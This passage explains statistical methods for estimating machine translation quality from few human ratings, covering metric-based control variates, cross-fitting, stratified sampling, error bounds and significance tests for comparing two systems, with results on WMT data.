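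Using the same ratings to estimate both the slope and the average causes two more problems. The estimate becomes slightly biased, because an unusual segment in the sample shifts both at once. This bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the sampling error, so it soon becomes negligible. The more serious problem is that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the estimated slope were exact. On the protein data with 20 ratings, they contained the true average only 87 percent of the time.

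Cross-fitting solves both problems but loses some precision. It splits the ratings in half, estimates the slope on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. The estimate is unbiased, and on the protein data its intervals were about as reliable as those based on human ratings alone. But each slope comes from half as many ratings, so for normally distributed data and a correlation of 0.4, the metric starts to help at 18 ratings instead of nine.

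### Spreading the sample over documents

A random sample can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to prevent. Suppose half of a test set comes from easy documents with an average penalty of 1, and half from hard ones with an average of 5. A random sample of 20 segments might include 13 hard ones, which would raise its expected average from 3.0 to 3.6. Stratified sampling fixes the number from each group in advance, here ten and ten. If group $l$ has $N_l$ of the $N$ segments and a sample average of $\hat\mu_l$, the estimate is

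$$\hat\mu = \sum_l \frac{N_l}{N}\,\hat\mu_l$$

Saldías and colleagues grouped segments by document, because segments from the same document tend to be similar in quality, and sampled each document in proportion to its length. They also tried groups of about 80 segments with similar metric scores. The table shows the average errors in penalty points.

| | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
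| Random sample, plain average | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Random sample, corrected with BLEURT | 0.158 | 0.260 |
| Random sample, corrected with ten metrics | 0.158 | 0.246 |
| Sample spread over documents | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Sample spread over metric-score groups | 0.157 | 0.246 |
| Spread over documents, corrected with ten metrics | 0.147 | 0.224 |
| Spread over metric-score groups, corrected with ten metrics | 0.156 | 0.244 |
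| More ratings for documents with more varied metric scores | 0.213 | 0.356 |

Spreading the sample over documents helped about as much as using the metrics did, and it requires no metric. Together, the two methods cut the error by 14 percent for English–German and 23 percent for Chinese–English. Grouping by metric score and then correcting with the metrics brought almost no further gain, because both steps use the same information.

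Saldías and colleagues combined the ten metrics by predicting each segment's penalty from the 25 rated segments with the most similar metric scores. They used this prediction, a small calibration fitted entirely to current ratings, as the control variate. This reduced the Chinese–English error by another 5 percent compared with BLEURT alone, but made no difference for English–German.

In theory, the best plan is to rate more segments in the documents where penalties vary most. But nobody knows that variation beforehand, and when Saldías and colleagues estimated it from metric scores, the results were worse than with random sampling. Updating the estimates after each new rating didn't help either. They leave the reason open, but small samples probably contributed. Each English–German rater had about 65 documents, while the smallest samples contained about 35 segments, so giving some documents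 extra ratings left even more of the others with none.

Saldías and colleagues then tested the best combination on data from 2021, using one version each of BLEURT and COMET that they had chosen beforehand. The error fell by 7 percent for English–German (from 0.203 to 0.188), 21 percent for Chinese–English (from 0.359 to 0.283) and 7 percent for English–Russian (from 1.601 to 1.482, where scores run from 0 to 100). The English–German gain was half as large as on the data used to develop the method.

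The improvement is also an average over many samples. In the development data, the combined method's average error for English–German was 0.147, but the errors had a standard deviation of 0.110. In practice, an evaluator draws just one sample, which may well give a worse estimate than a plain random sample would have.

### Knowing when to stop

Ideally, a rater could stop as soon as the estimate was accurate enough. That requires an upper limit on the error, and Saldías and colleagues tried Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores. With 95 percent confidence, the error of a sample average is at most

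$$t = R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40)}{2n}\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N}\right)}$$

where $R$ is the distance between the best and worst possible scores. For 70 of 710 segments and an $R$ of 25, the limit is about 3.9 points. Even the weakest machine system in the English–German data had an average penalty of only 3.0, so the limit says almost nothing. In the experiments, the limits were always above the true error, typically by about ten times the average error. Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account, did slightly worse because the samples were small.

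The limits are so loose because the inequality allows for the possibility that many unrated segments have a penalty of 25. When Saldías and colleagues replaced 25 with 4 for English–German and 7 for Chinese–English, the limits at a sample size of 10 percent became 0.61 and 0.90 points and held for about 96 percent of samples. But they chose 4 and 7 using the full ratings, which sampling is meant to avoid collecting. Even with these smaller values, a better estimator hardly tightened the limits. They therefore recommend deciding on the number of ratings first, then using documents and metrics to improve the estimate.

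### Comparing two systems

Most evaluations ask which of two systems is better. For this purpose, one can apply the same correction to the difference between their scores on each source segment. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, the estimated difference is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\Delta h_j - \lambda\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\Delta m_j - \frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}}\Delta m_j\right)$$

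Here $\Delta h_j$ and $\Delta m_j$ are the differences between the two systems' human and metric scores on source $j$, $L$ is the number of rated sources and $U$ the number of unrated ones. The best λ is the covariance of the two differences divided by $(1+L/U)$ times the variance of $\Delta m$. With that value, the metric saves a share of the ratings equal to

$$\frac{U}{L+U}\,\text{corr}(\Delta h,\Delta m)^2$$

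Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and at least 1,098 fully rated sources. They treated the difference between two systems over all the rated sources as the true difference. For each pair of systems, they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 sources with human scores and 800 more whose human scores they hid.

Gao and colleagues computed 95 percent confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores alone, which use the same range as the human ratings. The intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30 percent of the time, because averaging doesn't remove the metric's bias. For some pairs of Czech–Ukrainian systems, a test on 880 MetricX scores per system detected the difference less often than a test on 80 human ratings. When GEMBA's scores were combined with human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close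 to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from the ratings alone.

The savings are modest even with the best metric for each dataset. The table shows the squared correlation of the differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. This is the share of ratings saved when unrated sources far outnumber rated ones.

| | Best metric | Saving | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 14.0% | 1.3% |
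| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 11.2% | 4.3% |

Learned metrics save far more ratings than BLEU, but a team that would need 200 ratings without a metric would still need about 160 to 180 with a learned one. Gao and colleagues also counted how many ratings each metric saved in reaching a given chance of detecting a difference. Across metrics, these counts correlated with the predicted savings at 0.86 to 0.99.

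The savings are low partly because metrics correlate less with the difference between two systems' human scores than with one system's scores. For Chinese–English, the correlation averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems was 0.17 with the difference and 0.34 with one system's scores. Subtracting one system's scores from the other's removes the effect of source difficulty, which metrics predict comparatively well.

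Comparing the systems on the same sources is still worthwhile. For English–German, using different sources for each system more than doubled the variance of the human comparison, so sharing sources saves roughly 56 percent of the ratings, far more than any metric does. For English–Chinese, using different sources raised the variance by only 16 percent, and the best metric saved more ratings than sharing sources did.

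With few ratings, the choice of significance test also matters. The usual Z-test divides the estimated difference by its estimated standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good systems, for which a test at the 5 percent level should report a difference 5 percent of the time. With 20 rated sources, the Z-test for the combined estimate reported a difference in up to 12.3 percent of cases. The rate was 10.4 percent even when the data were normally distributed. When they used the true variances and covariance instead of estimates, the rate fell to between 4.1 and 5.2 percent, so the excess false positives came mainly from estimating these quantities from 20 ratings.

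A permutation test kept the false positive rate between 4.8 and 5.1 percent. It centres the metric differences, then randomly reverses the sign of the human and metric differences for each source, as if the two systems had swapped places. It recalculates the estimate each time, including λ, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original estimate. With only a few dozen ratings, the permutation test is safer than the Z-test, although it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically and detects real differences somewhat less often.

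None of these experiments counts disagreement between raters as a source of error in the final estimate. If one person rates the sample, the result estimates that person's average for the test set, and more ratings by the same person won't bring it closer to anyone else's. For Chinese–English, one rater's average typically differs from the other raters' by 0.83 points, almost three times the 0.290-point error of a plain random sample. To estimate how raters in general would score the test set, it is therefore better to divide the sample among several of them.
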